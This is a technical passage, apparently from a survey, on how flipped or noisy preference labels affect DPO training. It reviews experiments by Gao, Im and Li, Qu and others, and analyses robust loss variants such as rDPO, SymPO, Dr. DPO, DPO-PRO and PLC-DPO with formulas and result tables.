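Lin and colleagues tried both kinds of reward in this role with Gemma-2B. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new preference pair. The first round of ordinary DPO had raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 5.9 to 10.1. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 with the explicit reward and to 11.1 with the implicit one. The implicit reward's gain over those two rounds was a little over a quarter of the explicit reward's, but it didn't require training a second network.

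## What happens when labels are flipped in experiments

In theory, randomly flipping labels at a rate ε below one half multiplies their net push on the model by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. To test this, researchers reverse a chosen share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a model on it and measure how much worse the model becomes. The damage depends on what they measure and on how good the original labels were.

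### Adding noise to a known reward

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early label-flipping experiment with DPO in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They set β to 0.5 and trained T5-Large, which has only 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues.

Real preference data don't show which labels are correct, so for each task the researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and treated its scores as the truth. The fine-tuned T5-Large then generated eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these at random into four pairs, and the reward model labeled each pair. The noise rate is the share of labels that contradict the reward model's scores.

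The experiments used three kinds of noise. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model after dividing the reward difference by a temperature, so labels are wrong more often when the two responses have similar rewards. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing the scores, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

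The win rate in this experiment is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the DPO-trained model's response above the fine-tuned model's, so 50% means no improvement. When the noise rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points could lower it by 20 to 30. The win rate was still above 50% at a noise rate of 45%, but it fell below 50% when the labels were random.

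Part of this acceleration arises because win rate doesn't fall linearly with quality. Suppose that differences in quality between the two models' responses follow a bell curve, that clean labels give the trained model an average lead of two standard deviations, and that this lead shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε. The win rate would be 98% with clean labels, then 95%, 88%, 79%, 66% and 50% as the noise rate ε rises in steps of ten points. A steady loss of quality therefore lowers the win rate slowly at first and faster later, although the drop that Gao and colleagues measured above 40% noise was steeper still.

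The result at 50% noise shows that having only one label per pair is harmful. The responses get worse because each label is random and pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, with no opposing label for the same pair to cancel it.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between the three types of noise at the same rate. However, labels with stochastic noise still fit DPO's assumption that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. At a temperature of 1 they follow the assumed model exactly, yet by interpolation from the paper's settings, about 21% of the summarisation labels and 29% of the dialogue labels would count as noise. At other temperatures, all rewards in the model are divided by the temperature, which has the same effect on DPO's ideal solution as multiplying β by the temperature. At a noise rate of 45% on the summarisation task, the temperature was 8, so a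 β of 0.5 acted like a β of 4.

A developer should therefore respond to this noise by lowering β, and the experiment gives some support for this. Raising β generally failed to reduce the damage and in some cases made results worse, including under random and stochastic noise on the summarisation task. Higher dropout, which disables more of the network at random during training, was also harmful. These results are evidence against the usual advice to raise β for noisy data, at least when the noise has no systematic direction.

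### Why short training can withstand many flips

A model trained until it fits every label also learns the wrong ones, but developers usually stop training much earlier. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) therefore analyses a limited number of gradient steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. It covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1.

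In their setting, every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. One answer is right for half of the N training prompts, and the other is right for the rest. Training changes only the final layer, so the network's representation of each prompt stays fixed. These representations are points on a sphere in d dimensions, where the two groups of prompts form two clusters. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution on a sphere. Its density at a point x is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the direction of the cluster's centre and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. Let s = 2κ/d, and let 2φ be the angle between the two centres.

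The first step moves the final layer along the difference between the average prompts with each label. Flips shrink the expected step but don't change its direction. Sampling error is of order 1/√N and can be larger than the expected step when 1 − 2ε is small. If training is short, the boundary between the two answers stays close to the direction that the first step sets.

The theorem states that, with high probability, if the clusters are far enough apart and

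ε ≤ ½ − O(((2 + s) / s) · √(log N / N))

then the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most

c · exp(−d s² / (5(2 + s)))

where c is a constant. The limit on the error doesn't contain ε, so flips below the threshold don't weaken the guarantee at all. The threshold itself approaches one half as the dataset grows, and it is higher for tighter clusters. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is 0.47 when s is 1/8, 0.06 when s is 1/4, and about 10⁻¹⁵ when s is 1. A separate result covers the other end of the curve. At a flip rate of 50% the expected error is exactly one half, and the curve has no curvature there, so the error rises almost in a straight line as the flip rate approaches that point.

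The number of labels needed to keep the error low grows roughly as 1 / (s²(1 − 2ε)²), where ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, 30% requires 6.3 times as many, 40% requires 25 times and 45% requires 100 times. A dataset with several times more labels than clean data would require can therefore tolerate moderate flipping with little visible harm, but the error rises quickly as the flip rate approaches one half.

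The theorem is a useful guide to the shape of this curve but not to its values. Its full statement requires cos φ to be below 1/5 and tan φ to be at most √(log N), which can both hold only if the dataset has more than about 26 billion pairs. The first condition also requires the cluster centres to be at least 157° apart. Im and Li report the length of the representations in Llama-3.1-8B, how tightly they cluster, and the distance between the two cluster means. If these figures all describe the same representations, they imply that the centres are only about 8° apart in the better separated of the two datasets tested.

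The experiments nevertheless followed the predicted pattern. In simulations with 512-dimensional points, accuracy stayed nearly flat at low flip rates when the clusters were tight or there were many samples, and fell sooner otherwise. The researchers then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic's persona statements, which are about particular attitudes and have answers of at most six tokens. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for statements about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that can't communicate) than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The cluster means were 18.3 apart for the first attitude and 5.1 apart for the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters more widely and was also more robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was less robust.

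These tests check whether the implicit reward margin has the right sign on short answers like those in training. Flipped labels shrink margins long before they reverse them, so the quality of longer generated text can decline before any margin changes sign.

### Measurements from 2026

Comparisons of generated text do show damage at lower flip rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested flip rates of 10% to 30% and found that the quality of ordinary DPO's output fell steadily as the rate rose. *CompassDPO* flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, but left the test labels unflipped. Every method it tested, including those designed for noisy labels, got worse as the flip rate rose.

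Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summaries and the Anthropic dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped. For each flip rate they compared other methods with DPO trained on the same data, so their results don't directly show how far DPO declined. DPO's lead over IPO, which also has no correction for flips, gives an indirect measurement. GPT-5.1 judged responses to 800 prompts, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons DPO won minus the percentage IPO won.

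| Flip rate | 1 − 2ε | DPO's lead over IPO, summaries | DPO's lead over IPO, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 41.5 | 33.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 28.5 | 23.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 |

On both tasks the lead shrinks almost exactly in proportion to 1 − 2ε, as we would expect if flips scale down whatever each method learns. SimPO's gains in the experiment by Sun and colleagues shrank by nearly the same factor. The lead is still indirect evidence of this scaling, because IPO's own performance also changes with the flip rate and the comparison doesn't include the model before preference training.

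Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Larger models may separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, in which case Im and Li's analysis would predict smaller losses.

### Uniform flips and systematic errors

The finding that the type of noise hardly matters applies only to noise that doesn't favour a particular feature of responses, such as length or a confident tone, because all three types that Gao and colleagues used were of this kind. Even their Gaussian noise gives each response an independent error, whereas a real reward model tends to overrate similar responses together.

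Their test of data filtering shows that the type of noise can matter when a developer tries to remove it. Discarding pairs with small reward differences helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly affect close pairs. It did not help against random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. The filter also relied on the true reward, which a developer would not have.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trains Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data and compares random flips with length-dependent flips that teach the model that shorter responses are better. When 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent flips, Dr.DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, had lower reward accuracy than ordinary DPO. A correction designed for random errors can therefore be worse than no correction when the errors are systematic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also makes the chance of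 a flip depend on the pair. Of the methods it tested, DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive to flips, in both reward accuracy and win rate.

Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε, because their proof limits the number of flipped labels. This should be true if the flip rate doesn't depend on an example's representation. But if errors are concentrated in one region of a cluster, they change the direction of the first gradient step as well as its length, so even a dataset with a low average flip rate could train the model in the wrong direction.

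### Errors that were already in the data

Few datasets are clean before experimenters add flips, though experimenters usually call them clean. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, were wrong by a more trusted standard. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30% for Anthropic's dialogue data and chose the persona statements because they provide a cleaner baseline. Such estimates may overstate the share of real mistakes because they can count honest disagreement as error.

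Suppose that 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong and an experimenter flips 20% of all labels at random. Some flips correct existing errors, so the share of wrong labels rises only to 35%. Flipping 40% raises it to 45%. A graph showing results for 0% to 40% of labels flipped would therefore cover error rates from 25% to 45%. Two experiments with "20% noise" may also have very different error rates. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, 20% of labels contradict the reward used to evaluate the result, while flipping 20% of ordinary human labels could leave about a third of them wrong.

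Finding the original errors is difficult when each pair has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* considers an observer who knows the true reward difference d and assumes a 50% chance that the label was flipped. This observer's best guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a difference of 1 and 12% at a difference of 2. A real observer has to estimate d from the same noisy labels.

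*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) provides some evidence of label errors that were already in the data. Its method gives each pair a score for how likely its label is to be reversed. Among labels that the experiment left unflipped, those that a separate reward model rejected had higher scores than those it accepted in 78% of comparisons. Some of the rejected labels are probably wrong, although the score and the reward model could also share the same error.

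### Judges with the same biases as the labels

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. This makes the noise rate exact, but any bias in the reward model is then counted as quality. Bias shared by the labels and the scores can even make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction.

In the running example, suppose again that annotators overrate C, the worst response, by 2.5 points because it is longer. With a uniform reference, a β of 1 and equal numbers of each comparison, DPO produces a policy with an average true reward of 0.79, compared with 1.00 for the reference. If an experimenter then flips 20% of the labels, the average true reward rises to 0.89, because the flips weaken the policy's learned preference for C. A judge who shares the annotators' bias toward length would instead see the average fall from 2.15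 to 2.03.

Cho and colleagues used an open reward model to judge most of their experiments, and repeated some comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check how much the results depended on the judge. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels, their method beat DPO on 76.9% of the 80 Vicuna test prompts according to the reward model, but on only 61.3% according to Claude. On AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 61.4% for the reward model and 56.8% for Claude, which judged a sample of 200 prompts. Cho and colleagues used the same reward model and the same 80 Vicuna prompts for their main test with flipped labels, so the differences in that test may also be exaggerated.

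### Real disagreement in place of flips

*DeDPO* (2026) replaces artificial flips with labels from an AI annotator that sometimes disagrees with people. It trains diffusion models, which generate images, so its results may not carry over to text. The AI annotator's labels differed from human preferences in ways that were systematic rather than random. AI-generated labels are now common in language-model training too, and if their errors have a similar structure, experiments with uniform flips leave out the more harmful kind of error.

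To study ambiguity, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, which forces DPO to learn an arbitrary choice. They compared DPO with their own method, which can treat a pair as a tie, trained on the same data. Their method's win rate against DPO was 8.3 points above an even split before the replacement and 18.5 points above at 30%. The increase suggests that forced choices hurt DPO, but it doesn't show by how much, since the other method's performance may also have changed.

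They also applied their trained model to MultiPref, a dataset that records disagreement between human annotators, without training on it. The method's average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for those on which they diverged and 0.100 for those that most of them called a tie. The averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small, so the implicit reward margins behind these weights only weakly reflect how much people disagreed.

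## Losses designed for noisy labels

Most losses proposed for noisy preference data keep DPO's frozen reference policy and its formula for the implicit reward margin u, but change how the loss depends on u or how much each label counts. The simplest require the developer to know the flip rate ε. Others require only that the flip rate be below one half, and some estimate which labels are wrong.

### Conservative and robust DPO

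Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It assumes that every label has the same flip rate ε, and hedges by treating each recorded label as mostly right and partly wrong. If ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) is the DPO loss on a pair, the conservative loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(u) + ε · ℓ(−u)

In other kinds of classification, this technique goes by the name of label smoothing.

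Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption about flips, but their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(u) − ε · ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaging over the possible flips shows why. Let u be the margin in favour of the response that the correct label names. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(u) − εℓ(−u). With probability ε the label is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−u) − εℓ(u). In the average, the ℓ(−u) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(u) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(u), the DPO loss on the correct label.

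The gradient weight, which scales the push towards the recorded preference, follows from two slopes. The slope of ℓ(u) is −σ(−u), and the slope of ℓ(−u) is σ(u), or 1 − σ(−u). Substituting them gives these weights:

- DPO: σ(−u)
- Conservative DPO: (1 − ε)σ(−u) − εσ(u) = σ(−u) − ε
- Robust DPO: [(1 − ε)σ(−u) + εσ(u)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−u) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

A third way to use a known flip rate ε is to maximise the probability of the recorded label, allowing for the chance that it was flipped. This flip-aware likelihood has the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)], and the conservative loss is an upper bound on it. The table shows the gradient weights at a flip rate of 20%.

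| Margin u | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flip-aware likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Conservative DPO stops increasing the margin at u = log((1 − ε) / ε), or 1.39 here, where its weight reaches zero. Beyond that point the loss pulls the margin back, so a single wrong label can do only limited harm, as under IPO. When a pair has many labels and a share q of them favours one response, the margin settles at the log-odds of (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). This expression applies the flip formula a second time, to labels that already contain flips, so conservative DPO shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk.

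Robust DPO does the reverse. With many labels, its margin settles at the true log-odds. On a single label, however, its weight never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at a flip rate of 40%. As the margin grows, DPO's loss on one label levels off at zero, but robust DPO's keeps falling without limit. The same minimum weight applies to wrong labels and right ones, and the correction works only because right labels outnumber wrong ones. Even with several labels per pair, no finite margin minimises the loss if the share that agree is at least 1 − ε, such as four out of five at a flip rate of 20%.

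Chowdhury and colleagues reject the flip-aware likelihood because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. The two do differ in value, but with many labels, minimizing the flip-aware loss still recovers the true preference probability. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of labels, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u), equals the observed share, which happens when σ(u) is that probability. It therefore recovers the same margin as robust DPO. It gives little weight to a label that strongly disagrees with the model's prediction, whereas robust DPO gives such labels the most weight.

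The correction in robust DPO is also sensitive to the flip rate ε that the developer enters. Entering too low a rate corrects only part of the error. If the true preference is 90%, the actual flip rate is 20% and the developer enters 10%, the margin settles at 1.39, which is closer to the true margin of 2.20 than DPO's 1.05. Entering too high a rate can leave the loss with no finite optimum. If the actual rate is 10% and the developer enters 20%, the margin grows without limit.

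### The error bound for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far robust DPO's average true reward falls short of the optimal policy's. With high probability, for a policy with d parameters and n preference pairs, the shortfall is at most of order

√(κ · d / n) / (γ · β · (1 − 2ε))

Here κ measures coverage by comparing how much response features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the reference policy. The constant γ is the smallest slope of σ over the margins the policies can reach.

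The developer must know ε, and preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The log-probabilities must be linear in a set of features, up to normalisation, and the policy class must contain the optimal policy. The reference policy must generate the responses and cover every direction in the feature space. If the pairs in the dataset miss some directions, an extra term in the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For neural networks, part of the bound on the parameter error doesn't shrink with more data.

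Under the bound, noisy labels require 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean labels, the same factor as in Im and Li's analysis of short, uncorrected training. The correction removes the bias caused by flipped labels but can't recover the information lost to them.

The constants make the bound useless for numerical predictions about a language model. If the scores that determine log-probabilities can range from −100 to 100 and β is 0.1, γ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

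### Tests of robust DPO

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, with 40% of the labels flipped. They also trained separate reward models with the same losses and used them for PPO.

| Loss | Mean reward, direct training | Mean reward, reward model and PPO |
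|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO recovered all of the lost reward on an easy task when given the correct value of ε. The conservative loss made DPO slightly worse but helped the separate reward model. Ordinary PPO lost more reward than ordinary DPO, which counts against the claim that a separate reward model smooths out wrong labels by itself, although this is only one small task.

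The second test used the original labels of Anthropic's dialogues, whose flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 with robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The table shows the percentage improvement in win rate over the fine-tuned model that training started from.

| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
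|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Part of the difference may come from how far each loss moves the model in a short run. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, conservative DPO multiplies DPO's gradient by 1 − 2ε and robust DPO divides it by 1 − 2ε. Optimisers that normalise the size of each step would remove most of this initial difference.

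### Symmetric losses and Dr. DPO

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can choose a loss whose minimum doesn't depend on it. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals the same constant K for every u. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(u) = σ(−u), for which K is 1. If u is again the margin in favour of the correct response, the average loss under random flips is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(u) + ε · ℓ(−u) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(u) + ε · K

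Flips at any rate below one half rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, without moving its minimum. Nishimori and colleagues replace DPO's logarithmic loss with symmetric losses and call the method Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They tested symmetric losses for reward modelling on a synthetic task built from images of handwritten digits, and report that SymPO improves language models trained on noisy preferences. Symmetric losses don't give the same protection against errors that depend on a response's content.

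SymPO keeps the reference policy and the formula for the implicit reward, but it changes what the margin u means. If a share q of many labels favours a response, the average sigmoid loss is q − (2q − 1)σ(u). This is linear in σ(u), so the loss is lowest at an infinite margin for the majority's choice, even if the majority is only 51%. The implicit reward then shows which response most labels favoured but not how large the majority was, and β no longer sets a finite distance from the reference. Nishimori and colleagues' proof that the trained policy beats the reference requires only the correct ranking. In practice, the policy's drift from the reference slows because the gradient weight, σ(u)σ(−u), shrinks as the margin grows in either direction.

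Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, is closely related, although its starting point is different. It borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model to do well under the worst plausible reweighting of its data. The loss is

−β′ · log(average of σ(u)^(1/β′))

The average is over the pairs in a batch, and β′ is a new coefficient, separate from β. This loss multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a factor proportional to σ(u)^(1/β′). When β′ is 1, the factor is 7.4 times as large for a pair with a margin of 2 as for a pair with a margin of −2.

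Despite its name, the formula gives a best-case loss. It is the minimum, over all reweightings of the pairs, of the average loss plus β′ times the reweighting's KL divergence from the original data. A worst-case loss would give the most weight to the pairs with the highest losses, and many of those may be mislabelled.

When β′ is 1, minimising Dr. DPO's loss over a whole dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, because the average of σ(u) is one minus the average of σ(−u). Dr. DPO then has the same protection against random flips as SymPO. When β′ is above 1, the margin for a pair with many labels is finite and equals β′ / (β′ − 1) times the observed log-odds. A β′ of 2 doubles every margin, which roughly cancels the shrinkage from a flip rate of 20% but also doubles any margin that comes from annotator bias. This may help explain why Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO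 in *Learning Where It Matters*, where the flips depended on length.

### DPO-PRO and uncertain preferences

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, a method whose loss does account for the worst case. It treats the prompts and responses as reliable and only the preferences as uncertain. It needs a soft label q for each pair, an estimate of the share of people who prefer one response over the other. A developer can get q by averaging several votes, asking an LLM judge repeatedly or converting a reward model's scores.

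During training, an imaginary adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

where the developer chooses ρ. The adversary always shifts q by √(ρq(1 − q)) against the model's current preference, stopping at 0 or 1. Since ℓ(u) and ℓ(−u) differ by exactly u, the worst-case loss has a simple form as long as p stays between 0 and 1:

q · ℓ(u) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−u) + √(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |u|

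The first two terms are the DPO loss for a soft label, and the last penalises confidence, most heavily where the preference is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is exactly zero for any pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65. At q = 0.8, the last term lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.72.

DPO-PRO is a sensible way to handle ambiguous pairs, where ordinary DPO treats one response as the winner. It does not correct flipped labels, which pull q towards one half and so lead DPO-PRO to shrink the margin further. If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. For such data, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first, which gives a finite target like that of conservative DPO.

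The next table compares where the margin settles under each loss for a pair with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%. The true margin is 2.20.

| Loss | Many labels on the pair | One label on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | Unlimited |
| Conservative DPO | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | Unlimited |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 2.20 | Unlimited |
| Sigmoid loss | Unlimited | Unlimited |
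| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 2.09 | Unlimited |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.41 | Unlimited |

No loss in the table both recovers the true margin when a pair has many labels and stops at a finite margin when it has only one. With one label per pair, every method except conservative DPO still relies on shared parameters and early stopping to keep the model near its reference.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, treating a reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones. To simulate label flips at rate α, they replaced each probability q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by the reward model. For DPO-PRO, it shows the best result from three values of ρ.

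| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO | 32.6% | 27.8% | 24.1% |

The paper states that DPO-PRO outperforms the other methods at every noise level on measures based on the reward model. At α = 0.3, however, it came last, and Dr. DPO also led when GPT-4o-mini was the judge (38.8%, against 36.2% for DPO and 35.2% for DPO-PRO). DPO-PRO's lead at α = 0.6 is weak evidence of robustness, because most preferences are reversed at that rate and a method does better by learning less from them.

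In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a programme that allocates health workers' phone calls to mothers. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, Dr. DPO won 54.8% and DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, the order was reversed, and DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Noise tolerance does not easily explain why DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when its training data got worse, so this result needs to be replicated.

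### Finding wrong labels during training

The losses above apply one rule to every pair and use nothing beyond the current margin to estimate which labels are wrong. Other methods try to separate right from wrong labels as they train. ROPO (Robust Preference Optimization), which Liang and colleagues published in 2025, alternates between training with a loss that reduces the gradient from uncertain pairs and filtering out pairs that look mislabelled. It also uses rejection sampling, which generates candidate responses and keeps only some of them. Like robust DPO, it assumes that flips in both directions are equally likely.

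A filter loses whatever a mislabelled pair could have taught the model. PLC-DPO (Posterior Label Correction DPO), by Cho and colleagues, keeps every pair but can reverse its label or treat it as a tie. It first compares the pair's margin with those of other recent pairs:

z = (u − μ) / s

where μ and s are running estimates of the average margin and its standard deviation. The method then gives each pair three scores, using fixed starting values a₁, a₂ and a₃:

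- Correct label: a₁ + z / 0.55
- Flipped label: a₂ − z / 0.55
- Tie: a₃ − |z| / 1.15

A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, turns these into weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The corrected loss is

w₁ · ℓ(u) + w₂ · ℓ(−u) + w₃ · ℓ(−|u|)

The first term of PLC-DPO's corrected loss reinforces the recorded label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin towards zero. The first 7% of training uses only the ordinary DPO loss. After that, the method mixes in the corrected loss, more strongly for pairs where one of the three weights dominates. Cho and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for PLC-DPO to future work.

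Because the margin is standardised, a pair can have a negative z even when the model's ranking matches its label, if its margin is below average. Suppose the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 1. Its z is −1, and if the three starting values are equal, the flipped-label weight is 0.91. With the paper's default settings at full strength, the overall gradient weight would be about −0.47, so training would push the model away from a label that its ranking already matched.

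Even so, most of the method's gain seems to come from reversing labels. On the original UltraFeedback labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full method won 59.0% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. It won 51.6% without label reversal, and 53.4% when doubtful pairs were given less weight but not corrected. Removing the warm-up and the confidence rule lowered the figure to 48.9%, so correcting labels too early or too freely was worse than not correcting them.

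### Judging labels by a reward learned from them

PLC-DPO uses an implicit reward to assess each label, but the model may have learned that reward from the same label. If the model can fit every pair separately, training moves each pair's margin towards agreement with its label, and after enough training the implicit reward can't distinguish flipped labels from correct ones.

A pair's margin can help identify a wrong label when the margin comes mainly from training on other pairs. If 100 similar pairs share one margin and 80 of their labels are right, the margin contradicts only the 20 wrong ones. This works only if right labels outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs and the model generalises across them. The correction must also start after the model has learned the majority pattern but before it memorises the exceptions.

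Circular weights can even lead to exactly the right answer. The flip-aware likelihood has the same gradient as a procedure that weights each recorded label by the probability that it is correct,

(1 − ε)σ(u) / [(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)]

and weights its reverse by the remainder. This probability depends on the model's own margin, yet with many labels on a pair the margin settles at the true log-odds. RE-PO, the method from Cao and colleagues, uses posterior weights of this general kind.

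PLC-DPO's weights lack this property because they depend on how a margin ranks among other margins, not on an estimated flip rate. The method can therefore treat honest disagreement as error. In the running example, 12 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer C to A. Once the model has learned to favour A, PLC-DPO would tend to reverse those 12 labels and push the margin above its true value of 2. If most annotators share a bias, the labels that contradict the model are the correct ones, and reversing them would strengthen the bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors.

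They tested how well the method finds flipped labels by reversing 20% of UltraFeedback's labels at random. A flipped label received a higher flipped-label weight than an unflipped one in 73% of comparisons. The weights averaged 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for unflipped ones. Because unflipped labels were four times as common, they received about 62% of the total flipped-label weight. Some of them were probably wrong to begin with, since a separate reward model's rankings differed from 23% of the labels in a held-out sample.

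Detection failed when the researchers flipped hard pairs. A flipped label received the higher weight in only 29% of comparisons at a flip rate of 5%, which is worse than chance, in 49% at a flip rate of 20%, and in 59% at 30%. If hard pairs are those on which the model tends to contradict the original label, flipping the label makes it agree with the model, so the method cannot identify it as wrong from a disagreement.

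Waiting longer before correcting labels helped a little. When Cho and colleagues extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training on data with 20% of labels randomly flipped, the average win rate over three benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, although detection stayed at 73%.

### Learning how much to trust each label

Qu and colleagues let a small second network decide how much each label should count. Their theory starts with a weighted DPO loss in which labels for one response have weight g₁ and labels for the other have weight g₂. With many labels on a pair, of which a share q favours the first response, the margin settles at

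log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g₁ / g₂)

The right ratio of weights can therefore cancel the effect of any pattern of flips. If the better response is truly preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, labels for the better response need 3.2 times the weight of labels for the worse one.

The method finds such weights by training at two levels. The inner level trains the language model with the current weights, and the outer level adjusts the weights to improve the resulting model on a second objective. Qu and colleagues prove that this recovers the clean DPO solution, including its reference policy and implicit reward, if the outer objective uses clean preference probabilities and the weights can take any positive values.

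In practice, the method uses no clean labels. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and rewards the model for preferring the same response as it did for the original prompt. This outer step uses only pairs where the model's implied preference for one response is at least 60%. The theorem doesn't cover this substitute for clean labels. The substitute is also circular, because it checks the model's preferences only against the model's own preferences on other wordings of the prompt, so a model that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

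The weights still partly distinguish right from wrong labels. Qu and colleagues report the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs, from which one can calculate the flipped pairs' share of the total weight.

| Flip rate | Flipped labels' share of the weight, summaries | Flipped labels' share of the weight, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 33% | 39% |

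The method roughly halves the influence of wrong labels on summaries at the lowest flip rate, but makes almost no difference on dialogues at a 40% flip rate. The circular signal is therefore weakest when the most labels are wrong, as expected if the model needs a clear majority of correct labels to learn from.

Replacing the consistency test with clean labels brought no clear gain. On summaries at a flip rate of 40%, a version that used a small set of clean preference pairs in the outer step won 62.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the version without clean labels won 61.1%. On dialogues at a flip rate of 20%, the version with clean labels won 58.9% and the version without them won 65.1%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the clean set may have been too small to represent the full range of preferences.

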